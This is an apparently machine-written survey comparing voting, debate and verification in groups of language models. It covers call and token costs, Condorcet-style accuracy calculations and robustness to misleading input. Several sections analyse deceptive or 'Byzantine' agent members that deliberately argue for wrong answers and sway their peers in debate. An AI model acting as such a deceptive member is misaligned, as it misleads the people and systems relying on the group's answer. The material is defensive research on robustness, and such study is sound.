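# Efficiency, correctness and robustness to misleading input in groups of language models: voting, debate and verification compared

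## How groups of language models answer a question, and how cost, correctness and robustness are measured

A large language model is a program that calculates how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is to follow a given text. It writes an answer by picking one token, adding it to the text and repeating the calculation. These models make mistakes, and a simple remedy is to put the same question to several models, or several copies of one, and combine their answers. In some groups, the members answer separately and the group chooses by vote. In others, the members read each other's answers and revise their own, or a checker tests an answer before anyone relies on it. Research on such groups has grown fast. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 141 studies of debate between models, 14 of them from 2023 and 70 from 2025.

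An agent, or member, is one instance of a language model that produces answers or messages in a group. Motger and colleagues use the word for systems that also plan, remember and use tools. Many agents have these abilities, but an agent can help a group answer a question without them. A call is one request to a model.

Copies of the same model can disagree because the program usually draws each token at random, according to the computed probabilities, instead of always taking the most likely one. A different word early on can lead to different reasoning and a different answer. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states that identical agents draw every answer from one distribution with one set of parameters, so this randomness is their only source of variety. If the program always takes the most likely token (greedy decoding), identical copies with identical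 prompts give practically identical answers, and variety has to come from another source, such as the prompts. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), all models decode greedily and the agents receive prompts about their relations to one another. Mixing different models can also add variety, but 81.5 percent of the debate designs that Motger and colleagues examined use a single model.

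### Voting, debate and verification

Voting is the simplest design. The agents answer without seeing each other's work, and the most frequent answer wins. If five agents return 42, 42, 36, 42 and 40, the group's answer is 42. Researchers call the method self-consistency when all the votes are samples from one model. Voting is appealing because correct votes tend to outnumber independent mistakes. In *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, Krishnamaneni (2026) calculated that if nine voters each get 20 percent of yes-or-no questions wrong, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in only 1.96 percent of cases.

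Voting ignores the reasons behind each answer, and a correct answer in the minority loses. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a result by Bertalanič in which choosing the correct answer whenever any candidate contained it would have beaten voting by up to 32.3 percentage points. This single exploratory result shows that the loss can be large, but not how often it is.

A debate begins like a vote, with each agent answering independently in round 0. In round 1, every agent receives the question again with the answers and reasons from round 0, and writes a new answer, which may repeat its old one. Round 2 does the same with the answers from round 1, and so on for T rounds. A vote over the last answers then usually decides the result. Yilun Du and colleagues described this protocol in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023). They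 found that the agents usually reached agreement, though the protocol doesn't guarantee it, and that prompts which made the models less likely to change their answers led to longer debates and better final answers. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) uses a prompt of this kind, which tells an agent to change its answer only for a concrete logical reason, never because the others disagree.

Other researchers define debate somewhat differently. Some don't require a shared answer, and some have a judge decide. Motger and colleagues use a working definition in which two or more agents discuss the same task and can present opposing arguments over several rounds, which excludes one-way feedback. They counted 151 distinct designs that met this definition. Of these, 72.2 percent let every agent communicate with every other, 86.1 percent pass messages on word for word, and 39.1 percent leave the final decision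 to a judge.

In verification, a program or another model checks an answer before it is used. *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus* (2026) uses an external tool where the task allows one (checking a mathematical answer, running unit tests on code, matching a claim against retrieved documents) and an independent judge model elsewhere. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), where the answers are computer programs, the check runs each program on a fixed fifth of the test cases, so it misses any bug that appears only on other inputs. A judge model can fail in a different way, by accepting code that looks right but is wrong.

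Verification can follow a vote. In Krishnamaneni's model, the verifier's verdict replaces the majority's in the cases that a rule selects for checking. Verification can also be part of a debate. In the protocol from *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026), each agent scores its peers' answers before using them. Many real systems combine voting, debate and verification.

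### Where misleading input enters

False content in the question, or in a document that all the members read, reaches everyone at round 0, before any of them writes anything, so their mistakes are no longer independent. Krishnamaneni's model includes such a shared fault, which occurs in 10 percent of cases and raises each voter's error rate from 20 to 80 percent. This raises the overall error of the nine-vote majority from 1.96 to 11.57 percent. When the members agree in a case with a shared fault, they may all be relying on the same bad source.

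An honest mistake occurs when one member miscalculates or misremembers while following the protocol. In a vote, the mistake affects only that member's vote, but in a debate the other members read it in the next round and may adopt it. Tian, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking*, call such answers "erroneous memories" and show a mathematics problem on which an agent that was right at first adopted another's error.

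A deceptive member deliberately argues for a wrong answer. It has not been misled itself, and its message first affects the peers that read it. In a plain vote, members don't read each other's messages, so a deceptive member contributes only its own vote. In a debate, it can also influence its peers, and in some networks it can send different messages to different neighbours. Lee and colleagues borrow the word "Byzantine" from the study of unreliable computer networks for any member that sends out unreliable information, and divide such members into faulty and adversarial ones. The receiver of a message cannot tell which kind sent it, but the difference shows over time because a faulty member may correct itself in a later round.

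*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studies mixed cases, giving false information to some or all members of a five-agent group, none of which is meant to deceive. This resembles a false shared source when all five members are misinformed, and an honest mistake with an outside cause when only one is.

### Calls, tokens and rounds

With N agents, a vote takes N calls. A debate of T rounds takes N(1+T) calls, because each agent answers once alone and then once per round. If each agent also scores its peers in every round, it makes two calls per round, one to score and one to revise, so the total is N(1+2T), the formula Lee and colleagues give for their protocol. The following totals are for five agents, two rounds and answers of 500 tokens.

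| Design | Calls | Calls for N=5, T=2 | Answer tokens that agents read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | N | 5 | 0 |
| Debate | N(1+T) | 15 | about 25,000 |
| Debate with peer scoring | N(1+2T) | 25 | up to about 50,000 |

Counting calls alone misses most of the token use, so the last column counts the tokens that agents read. In each round of a full exchange, each of the N agents reads all N answers from the previous round, including its own. If each answer has L tokens, the agents read N²L tokens per round and N²TL over T rounds. For five agents, two rounds and 500-token answers, that is 25 × 2 × 500 = 25,000 tokens. Ten agents would make twice as many calls but read four times as many tokens, or 100,000. Writing grows more slowly, in proportion to the number of agents. The five-agent debate writes 15 answers, or 7,500 tokens, compared with 2,500 for the vote. Tian and colleagues derive the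 same N² term and add the tokens of the question, which every call repeats. They also find that the term can double if agents evaluate the previous answers before revising, because they then read those answers twice.

Measurements agree with the algebra. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), prompt tokens grew faster than linearly with the number of agents in a debate, but linearly when each agent worked alone and revised its own answer. The faster growth occurs when every agent reads every other agent's answer, so a designer can avoid it by limiting how many answers each agent reads. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) gives the context for N agents as N × K, where K is the number of peer answers each agent receives. If K is fixed at two, doubling the number of agents only doubles the amount of text read.

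Agents read more tokens when they reread every earlier round instead of only the last one, and *Cross-Modal Memory Compression for Efficient Multi-Agent Debate* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many. In the example above, the agents would read 12,500 tokens in round 1 and 25,000 in round 2, or 37,500 in all. In the paper's test on school-level mathematics, a debate among only three agents accumulated more than 59,000 tokens and exceeded the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once.

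Reading the same documents repeatedly can use more tokens than the square term does. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) gives token counts for a debate of seven calls on questions that come with about 2,000 tokens of documents. The agents wrote 518 tokens per question and read about 14,000, nearly all of them from rereading those documents.

Reading peers' messages can also reduce correctness. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) treats the context window as space shared by reading and reasoning, so each additional peer's message leaves an agent less room to reason. When space is short, the loss can outweigh the benefit of an extra vote, so that a larger group does worse.

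Papers number their rounds differently, so anyone applying these formulas to published results has to check the numbering. *Relational Priors* counts one independent answer and two revisions as "three answer rounds", while *Minority Sentinel* labels the same sequence round 0 and rounds 1 to 2. Tian and colleagues, Wu and colleagues, and Zhu and colleagues start at 1, while *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) starts at 0, as the formulas above do. For five agents, "three rounds" can therefore mean 15 calls or 20. Some debates also stop early, which makes N(1+T) the maximum number of calls. For example, the baseline debate in *ARLArena* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ends as soon as a majority agrees.

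A fair comparison gives the designs an equal budget, which can be counted in model calls or in tokens. *MADIAVE* (2025), a study of extracting product attributes, fixes the budget at ten calls, which can go to two agents with five answers each, five agents with two answers each, or one agent that answers ten times. It counts calls because context grows unevenly and tokens are hard to match in practice. Counting calls favours debate, which can use more tokens per call. Tian and colleagues compared a vote over six samples with a debate in which three agents each answered twice. Both make six calls, but in most of their tests the vote used about half as many tokens. Matching the number of tokens the models generate does not equalise total use either. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), a debate that generated 1.06 times as many tokens as a nine-sample vote used 3.42 times as many in total and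 took 1.61 times as long.

Money is perhaps the fairest common unit, since providers charge different rates for the text a model reads and the text it writes. Ranking methods by price can also give an unexpected order. On long tasks with Claude Opus 4.8, *VeriHarness* (2026) priced its own checking method at $3.92 per task, about half the cost of majority voting. Voting cost more because its prompt in that study had to contain ten long attempts at once. Many studies give no such figures. Motger and colleagues found that studies rarely report accuracy together with tokens or time, and they consider comparisons across studies unreliable when design choices are not stated.

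### Correctness and robustness

Correctness is the share of questions on which the group's final answer matches a known right answer. The result depends on whose answers are counted. In one run by Lee and colleagues, a group of four strong members, two weak ones and a deceptive one answered competition mathematics problems. The members' final answers were 53.1 percent accurate on average, but the majority answer among the non-deceptive members was correct on 79.0 percent of the problems. The low average mostly reflects the weak members, whose accuracy was 26 percent, and the deceptive member, which was not expected to answer correctly. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026) leaves out the designated deceiver when it counts how honest members change their answers, which makes sense if the aim is to measure how deception affects the other members.

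Robustness is measured by running the same system with and without misleading input. The less accuracy drops when the misleading input is added, the more robust the system. *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) compares honest and contaminated runs, and found that a deceptive agent drew some members towards a false answer and left others more uncertain. Both effects lower accuracy, though a user may well prefer a group that admits doubt to one that is confidently wrong.

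The size of a drop in accuracy can be misleading on its own. *Misinformation Propagation* varied the number of misinformed members in groups of five that voted on 382 items from WinoGrande, a common-sense test with two options per question.

| Model | Clean accuracy | One member misinformed | All five misinformed | Fall from clean to all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 79.3% | 65.4% | 17.3 points |
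| GPT-OSS-120B | 77.5% | 77.5% | 61.5% | 16.0 points |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 72.0% | 69.4% | 50.5% | 21.5 points |

Llama-3.3-70B gives more right answers than GPT-OSS-120B in every column, including those with misinformation, even though GPT-OSS-120B is the most robust of the three by the fall in accuracy alone and loses nothing to one misinformed member. Each figure has an uncertainty of about four or five points either way, so the difference between falls of 16.0 and 17.3 points means little. The fall can also mislead because a group with low accuracy before misinformation is added has less to lose. A group that guesses at random on two-option questions would score 50 percent with or without misinformation and count as perfectly robust. Robustness is therefore better judged by accuracy in both runs, with the fall as a supplement.

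### When the aims really conflict

There is a trade-off between accuracy on clean questions and accuracy under misleading input when, at equal budget, no available design is best on both. Suppose design A gets 85 percent of clean questions and 60 percent of misleading ones right, while design B gets 80 and 75 percent. A is more accurate overall if fewer than a quarter of the questions contain misleading input, and B is more accurate if more than a quarter do. If a third design scored 86 and 76 percent with the same budget, it would be best on both and the trade-off would disappear.

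In Krishnamaneni's model, a verifier can check only about a quarter of the cases, and the best simple rule for choosing them depends on how strong the misleading evidence is. When the shared fault makes each voter wrong 80 percent of the time, checking the closest votes leaves a 7.93 percent error and checking at random leaves 9.06 percent. When the fault makes each voter wrong 90 percent of the time, checking at random is better, at 9.41 percent against 9.98, because the worst mistakes are now among the unanimous votes. A third rule is to check the cases where the expected reduction in error is largest. With the same number of checks, it does as well as checking the closest votes in the milder condition and beats both rules in the harsher one, at 6.73 percent. But it requires knowing how often the voters and the verifier err at each margin of the vote, and someone running a real system would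 have to estimate those rates from cases whose right answers are already known.

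## The case for independent voting

The first argument for voting is that it takes less computation than debate. Five agents make five calls in a vote and fifteen in a two-round debate, and voters don't use tokens reading each other's answers. Voting is also faster. All five calls can run at once, so the group answers about as fast as its slowest member, while the debate needs three successive stages.

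Voting also limits what a deceptive member can do, since that member controls only its own vote and nobody else's reasoning. If it replaces a member who would have voted for the right answer, the right answer loses one vote and a wrong answer gains one, so the right answer's lead shrinks by at most two. With two options and an odd number of voters, this changes the result only when the right answer would have won by one vote. The limit holds however clever the deceptive member is, and whether or not the honest members err independently.

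### The Condorcet jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the classic argument for majority votes in 1785. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the assumptions of his jury theorem: there are two options, every voter picks exactly one, all voters have the same chance of being right, that chance is above one half, and the votes are independent. Independence means that one voter's mistake gives no information about whether another voter is mistaken. Under these conditions, the majority of a larger (odd-numbered) group is right more often, and its accuracy approaches 100 percent as the group grows. If each voter is right less than half the time, larger groups do worse. For example, five voters who are each right 40 percent of the time produce a correct majority only 31.7 percent of the time.

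If five honest voters are each right 70 percent of the time, exactly three are right in 30.9 percent of cases, exactly four in 36.0 percent and all five in 16.8 percent, so the majority is right in 83.7 percent. If a member who always votes for the wrong answer replaces one of them, the majority is right only when at least three of the four remaining honest voters are right, which happens in 65.2 percent of cases. The whole loss of 18.5 points comes from the three-to-two wins, because in three fifths of these the deceptive member replaces someone who would have been right. Larger groups have fewer such narrow wins, so they lose less.

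| Voters | All honest | One always wrong | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83.7% | 65.2% | 18.5 points |
| 9 | 90.1% | 80.6% | 9.5 points |
| 11 | 92.2% | 85.0% | 7.2 points |

Adding voters therefore increases robustness but requires more calls. Eleven voters, one of them deceptive, do slightly better than five honest ones and still make fewer calls than a two-round debate among five models.

Adding voters helps even if the number of deceptive members grows with the group, up to a point. With three always-wrong members among fifteen, the majority is right 72.4 percent of the time, compared with 65.2 percent for one among five. The improvement depends on right votes making up more than half of all votes on average. When honest members are right 70 percent of the time, the deceptive share must stay below about 28.6 percent. Above that share, adding voters in the same proportions makes the majority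 less accurate.

In *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents*, Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik (2026) similarly conclude that who can talk to whom hardly matters if a task has one hidden answer and the agents' errors are independent. Under these conditions, the error of a vote falls exponentially with the number of agents. They add that communication can matter a great deal for tasks such as proofs and programs, which consist of many connected claims.

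### A model in which debate adds nothing on average

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which members don't become more accurate by reading each other's answers. If they did, as supporters of debate might argue, the final vote would start from an individual accuracy above 70 percent.

In the model, each agent has a positive weight for each of K possible answers. To answer a question, it draws a list of probabilities that add up to one from a Dirichlet distribution set by these weights, then draws an answer using those probabilities. Averaged over both draws, the chance of giving an answer is its weight divided by the total. With two possible answers, an agent with weight 3 on the right one and 2 on the wrong one is right 60 percent of the time. Weights of 30 and 20 also give 60 percent, but new evidence changes the agent's belief less.

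The first theorem covers a plain vote among N identical agents. Let Δ be the gap between the average probability of the right answer and that of the most likely wrong one. If N is greater than K/Δ², the vote is right with a probability of at least

1 − exp(−N(Δ/√K − 1/√N)²).

The proof shows that the vote shares probably stay close to the underlying probabilities, and that the right answer wins whenever their total deviation is smaller than Δ. The right answer only has to be the most likely one, whereas Condorcet's theorem requires its probability to be above one half.

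The bound is of little use for small groups. With five agents and four options, it applies only if Δ is above 0.89. Choi and colleagues therefore give a second bound, 1 − exp(−2N(p − ½)²), for agents whose probability p of being right is above one half. For five agents that are each right 70 percent of the time, it guarantees a group accuracy of only 33 percent, although the exact figure with two options is 83.7 percent. The bounds explain why more votes help, but they are too loose to predict the accuracy of a five-agent group.

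For debate, the model adds a rule for changing the weights. After reading the answers from the previous round, an agent adds 1 to an answer's weight for every agent that gave it, itself included. Suppose each of five agents starts with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on the wrong one, which is a 60 percent belief in the right answer. If four of the five answers are right, the weights become 7 and 3, and belief rises to 70 percent. If only two are right, the weights become 5 and 5, and belief falls to 50 percent. On average three are right, so the weights become 6 and 4, and belief stays at 60 percent.

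In general, if an agent has total weight S and belief p in the right answer, and reads n answers that are each right with probability p, its expected new belief is (pS + pn)/(S + n) = p. Belief is therefore a martingale, a process whose expected next value always equals its present value. It can rise or fall in any one debate, but its average over many debates stays the same. As *When Debate Helps* (2026) points out, the update reflects how often an answer appears, not whether it is correct.

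The proof requires each agent's belief to match the average belief of the agents it reads. Identical agents that all read each other meet this condition. Choi and colleagues show that agents arranged in a line or a ring may not meet it.

The theorem is about the average member's accuracy. In the same model, the final vote can become less accurate even when that average doesn't change. With the weights of 3 and 2, a vote among the five agents is right 68.3 percent of the time in round 0 and 66.7 percent after one round of debate. All five have now read the same answers, so if round 0 had more wrong answers than expected, they all become more likely to be wrong.

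### Voting and debate on seven benchmarks

Choi and colleagues also compared the designs in practice, with five copies of a small model answering questions from seven benchmarks. These covered arithmetic, school mathematics (GSM8K), professional medicine, formal logic, sentence completion (HellaSwag), common sense (CommonsenseQA) and judging which of two texts is more helpful or less harmful. The debates lasted two, three or five rounds and took three forms. In full debate, every agent read all the other agents' answers. In sparse debate, each read only some of them, and in central debate, one agent combined the answers. The table gives average accuracy over the seven benchmarks.

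| Design | Rounds | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | – | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Full debate | 2 / 3 / 5 | 73.8 / 71.1 / 70.5% | 69.3 / 67.9 / 67.6% |
| Sparse debate | 2 / 3 / 5 | 73.3 / 72.2 / 71.6% | 69.9 / 67.9 / 67.5% |
| Central debate | 2 / 3 / 5 | 65.5 / 66.1 / 66.7% | 60.9 / 60.5 / 56.7% |
| Vote | 0 | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Voting has the best average accuracy for both models and uses a third as many calls as the best debates. For Qwen, though, the lead comes entirely from the two mathematical benchmarks. In arithmetic, voting scored 99.0 percent and the two-round full debate 76.0. On the other five benchmarks, the same debate averaged 70.3 percent and voting 69.1. For Llama, voting kept a small lead on those five, with 66.1 percent against 64.6 for the best debate. The results are stronger evidence that debate's extra calls brought little or no gain in accuracy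 than that voting is more accurate on every kind of question.

The gap between voting and debate was smaller with stronger models. With Qwen2.5-32B, the vote scored 94.3 percent on school mathematics and the best debate scored 94.0. With three GPT-4 agents, the best debate stayed within about one point of the vote on each of four benchmarks. Other comparisons at equal compute have given mixed results.

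The way a program extracts the final answer from each response can also determine whether debate or voting scores higher. Using an extraction method from earlier research on debate, Choi and colleagues measured 75.3 percent for debate and 67.0 percent for voting on school mathematics. When they told the agents to put their answers in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7 percent and voting 94.0 percent. Some of debate's earlier advantage may have come from programs failing to read correct answers.

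#### Does belief behave like a martingale?

In five of the six debate series in the table, average accuracy is lower after five rounds than after two. The table shows accuracy after the final vote, which can fall even when the theorem holds, so this doesn't refute the theorem by itself. The average accuracy of the individual members, which Choi and colleagues report separately, is a better test. It often changes little between rounds. Qwen's members were right on 79.0 percent of the sentence-completion questions in round 1 and 78.7 percent in round 5. In formal logic, though, their accuracy fell in every round, from 49.4 to 40.5 percent. That benchmark has only 126 questions, so chance may explain part of the fall.

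A larger drop happened before round 1, where the series begins, because by then the agents have already read each other's responses once. The single-agent runs are the nearest measure of accuracy before that exchange. In those runs, Qwen answered 81.4 percent of the arithmetic questions correctly, while in round 1 the Qwen agents averaged 54.0 percent. The corresponding figures for school mathematics are 87.1 and 77.4 percent. A martingale doesn't predict losses like these. Debate lowered accuracy here, which helps the practical case for voting but means the theorem doesn't explain much of voting's lead.

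Choi and colleagues also tested sparse debates about formal logic more directly by repeating the next round five times from the same starting point. The average accuracy after the round was always within 2.3 points of the accuracy before it. So the model can fit some later rounds well and still not fit the first exchange.

One reason for the mismatch is that real agents read arguments as well as answers. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) extends the model to include each agent's private criticism of what it reads. If this criticism favours the right answer more than the agent's current belief does, belief in that answer drifts upwards. By the same reasoning, bad criticism would make it drift downwards. Zhu and colleagues prove a similar upward drift for agents that give more weight to confident answers, provided that confident answers are more likely to be correct. *Efficient Multi-Agent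 Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) presents the martingale theorem alongside a theorem by Hu and colleagues, which gives conditions under which debate beats a majority vote. The two theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions about how agents use what they read.

#### Making debate favour right answers

Choi and colleagues tried to create an upward drift. In one version, an agent that gave the right answer kept it for the rest of the debate. With Qwen, this raised the average for a five-round full debate to 82.9 percent, well above the vote's 76.9. But the method requires knowing the right answers in advance, so the result only shows how much a group could gain if its members never abandoned a correct answer.

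Two other versions used the majority answer in place of the answer key. In the first, agents that agreed with the previous round's majority kept their answers. In the second, each agent adopted the majority answer with a probability of 30 percent and otherwise generated a new answer. Both averaged about 76.3 percent in two-round full debates, compared with 73.3 percent for ordinary debate in the same comparison. They closed most of the gap between ordinary debate and the vote, but still scored slightly below the vote, which used a third as many calls.

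### Errors that members share before they talk

Condorcet's independence assumption is the weakest part of the case for voting. Even when samples from one model are drawn separately, a misleading question can cause errors in all of them. A model that is always right on 70 questions out of 100 and always wrong on the other 30 has an average accuracy of 70 percent, as in the worked example, but a vote among any number of copies also scores 70 percent. Voting corrects mistakes that vary from one sample to the next, but not mistakes that the model makes consistently.

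Using different models helps less than one might expect. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave 1,000 pairs of sentences to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli counted the majority view of 100 human annotators as correct. The models' vote was right on 72.0 percent of the pairs, and the best single model was right on 71.8 percent. In a simulation where the models kept their error rates but voted independently, the majority was right about 94 percent of the time.

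Kohli converts this overlap into an effective number of independent votes. If k voters have an average correlation of φ between their errors, the number is k/(1 + (k − 1)φ). Here φ was 0.391, so nine models were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same average correlation can't raise the number above 1/φ, or about 2.6. This undermines the case for making more calls to gain robustness, because the eleven-voter group in the earlier example was safe because its votes were independent.

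Some of these sentence pairs are ambiguous, so a model that disagrees with most annotators isn't always clearly wrong. But even on the pairs where at least 80 percent of the annotators agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes. Choosing models from different companies made little difference. The most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The pattern also appears in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. The majority was right on 84.3 percent of the questions and the best single model on 90.5 percent. When models failed on the same question, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. Yet on 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model was right, so the vote often failed to select a correct answer that the group had produced.

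Shared errors also make agreement less informative. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulated 14 advisers who were each right 70 percent of the time. If the advisers are independent, all 14 are wrong on about one question in 20 million. This rises to roughly one in 2,000 at a correlation of 0.2 and one in 66 at 0.5. In Kohli's test, all nine models agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 29 of them.

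*Minority Sentinel* examined disagreements among three models from different companies, which answered 1,754 questions and split two to one on 686 of them. The single dissenter was right in 175 of these splits, or 25.5 percent. With two options per question, independent voters would produce about the same rate if each were right three quarters of the time. But on CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question, the dissenter was right in 47 percent of splits. The figure would be about 13 percent if the members were independent, were right 60 percent of the time and spread their errors evenly over the four wrong options. Two members therefore seem to have chosen the same wrong option far more often than they would by chance. However, the splits were counted after two rounds of debate, so some of the agreement may have come from the discussion.

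Overruling the majority safely is hard. When GPT-4o read the debates and decided which side was right, it correctly sided with the minority 70 times but overturned 94 correct majorities. A small statistical classifier did better, with 39 correct reversals and 9 incorrect ones, using features such as how often members changed their minds and how much support each side's reasoning received. That raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, out of a possible 10.

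### Voting on every step of a long task

Voting can help much more when a task has many small steps. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. A model that gets 99.9 percent of moves right has practically no chance of completing them all without an error.

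Their system, MAKER, gives each move to a fresh agent, which sees the general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. Several agents answer independently, and the system keeps asking until one answer leads every other by K votes. If each vote is right with probability p and there is one competing wrong answer, the right one wins with probability

1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^K).

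This rule saves calls because voting ends quickly on easy steps. At p = 0.7 and K = 3, it is right 92.7 percent of the time with an average of 6.4 calls, while a fixed vote needs more than 11 calls to match that accuracy. At p = 0.999 and K = 3, it fails on about one step in a billion, which gives a 99.9 percent chance of finishing the million-step puzzle. The required K grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

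MAKER used GPT-4.1-mini with K = 3 and solved the puzzle without an error. It also discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these tended to come from confused reasoning and to have correlated errors. Errors on the remaining answers were close to independent. In two separate runs over 10,000 sampled steps, no step failed in both runs.

Voting would still work with a deceptive member, but it would need more model calls. Suppose one member casts a wrong vote on every step. At p = 0.999 and K = 3, the chance of a perfect run falls to about 35 percent. Raising K to 4 restores it to 99.9 percent, but most steps then take six calls, compared with three at K = 3 without the deceptive member.

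The method depends on the right answer being the most likely one at every step. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) applied the same voting rule to Checkers Jumping, a puzzle about swapping two rows of pieces. With 11 pieces on each side, voting raised the success rate of OpenAI's o4-mini from 14 to 76 percent. With 12, the success rate with voting was only 16 percent, because the model was wrong more than half the time on a few hard steps, and extra votes only reinforced the mistake. Letting the model look several moves ahead whenever the votes disagreed raised success to 56 percent. Different models found different steps hard, so a mixed group might do better here than Kohli's results on sentence pairs suggest.

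### Answers that can't be counted

Voting requires a way to recognise automatically when two answers are the same. MAKER counts only exact matches, which suits a puzzle move but not an essay or a long program. When Choi and colleagues tested news summaries, they had no majority to count, so they compared the best agent's summary in each round and found little change. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) points out that the martingale theorem assumes a finite list of answers, so the theorem gives no reason to expect debate to be neutral in open-ended writing.

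Even when a program can match the answers, a vote can take some account of the reasoning behind them. Sakai, Song and Larson (2026), in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, drew 128 samples per question from a small model and divided them into 16 groups. Groups with little internal agreement passed most of their voting weight to groups with similar reasoning. This raised accuracy on 12,032 exam questions from 40.7 percent to 42.2 percent, with no discussion between the samples. Picking the right answer whenever any group had it would have raised accuracy to only 44.7 percent, because on most of the questions the vote got wrong, none of the groups had the right answer.

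## The case for debate

A vote can only choose among the answers its members propose. If one member in three has the right answer, that answer loses the vote, and if nobody has it, no voting rule can produce it. Supporters of debate argue that exchanging reasons can help in both cases. A member that sees where its calculation went wrong can correct it, even if most of the group made the same mistake. A member can sometimes also build a right answer from the sound parts of several wrong ones.

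Debate also lets members challenge false claims from a bad source, which voting does not. Kim and Torr (2025), in *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE*, argue that counter-arguments can repair an early error, while voting only averages over whatever lines of reasoning the model produces. They also warn that members with similar training can reinforce a shared error.

Choi and colleagues found poor results for ordinary debate, but other patterns of debate might do better. In the usual pattern, every member reads every answer and the group then votes. According to Motger and colleagues, researchers settled on this pattern by convention, without systematically comparing it with others.

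### The 2023 protocol

The debate pattern comes largely from *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. Du and colleagues gave copies of GPT-3.5 a problem and asked each to explain its reasoning and finish with an answer. In each later round, a program pasted the others' full responses into each copy's conversation and asked for an updated answer. Debates were longer and more accurate when the prompt offered the other opinions as "additional advice" than when it asked for an update "based off" them, which produced quick agreement.

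Most tests used three agents and two rounds. The independent answers are labeled round 1 in the paper's illustrations, so a debate probably took six model calls, compared with three for the vote.

| Method | Arithmetic | School mathematics | Exam questions | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 67.0% | 77.0% | 63.9% | 66.0% |
| Single agent reviewing its own answer | 72.1% | 75.0% | 57.7% | 68.3% |
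| Vote | 69.0% | 81.0% | – | – |
| Debate | 81.8% | 85.0% | 71.1% | 73.8% |

The first three tasks had about 100 questions each, so debate's four-point lead over voting in school mathematics could be chance. Its lead of almost 13 points in arithmetic is less likely to be chance, although Choi and colleagues later found voting 23 points ahead on arithmetic with a different model. Du and colleagues left out the vote for the last two tasks because they considered the answers hard to compare. That is true of the biographies, but the exam questions were multiple choice, so a vote was possible. Accuracy in arithmetic rose with more agents, and with more rounds up to about four.

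In some debates, the group found the right answer even though every member started with a wrong one. In one problem, a 200 GB file downloads at 2 GB per minute, but 40 percent of the way through, a restart takes 20 minutes and the download has to begin again. ChatGPT first answered that the download would take 120 minutes in total, because it counted only the remaining 120 GB after the restart, and Google's Bard answered 100. After reading Bard's attempt, ChatGPT counted the whole file again and got the right answer, 40 + 20 + 100 = 160 minutes. A vote over the first answers could not have produced 160. On 20 school problems, ChatGPT alone solved 14, Bard alone solved 11, and the two solved 17 in debate. Other debates ended with every agent confidently affirming a wrong answer.

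### How one message can help or harm

Suppose a shop raises the price of an $80 coat by 25 percent and later cuts the new price by 25 percent. Two of three agents assume the changes cancel out and answer $80. The third calculates that the price rises to $100 and then falls by $25 to $75. A majority vote returns $80. In a debate, the other two read the third agent's reasoning and can check with one multiplication that 25 percent of $100 is $25. If either of them switches to $75 and the third agent keeps its answer, the group returns $75.

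Now suppose that two agents correctly answer $75 and the third answers $80, arguing that equal percentages cancel out. A vote returns the right price. In a debate, the two correct agents read the third agent's short, plausible argument, and if one of them accepts it while the third keeps its answer, the group is wrong. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) reports one debate in which peers corrected a mistake and another in which they talked an agent out of sound reasoning.

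The value of debate depends on how often members switch from a wrong answer to a right one, and how often they do the reverse. Suppose that in a group of three split two to one, the lone member always keeps its answer and the other two decide independently. Each has a 50 percent chance of switching if it is wrong and a 10 percent chance if it is right. Debate then produces a right majority in 75 percent of the groups that started with one right member, and a wrong majority in 19 percent of those that started with one wrong member. It beats a vote on such splits if the lone member is right more than about one time in five. In *Minority Sentinel*, lone dissenters were right about one time in four, though this was after two rounds of discussion.

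The same reasoning works for the average member. Let x be the share of members that are right, c the chance that a wrong member becomes right in the next round, and h the chance that a right member becomes wrong. The new share is x(1 − h) + (1 − x)c, which is larger than x only if

c/h > x/(1 − x).

If 30 percent of members are right, c/h has to exceed only 0.43. If 80 percent are right, it has to exceed 4, because the group has four times as many right answers to lose as wrong ones to correct.

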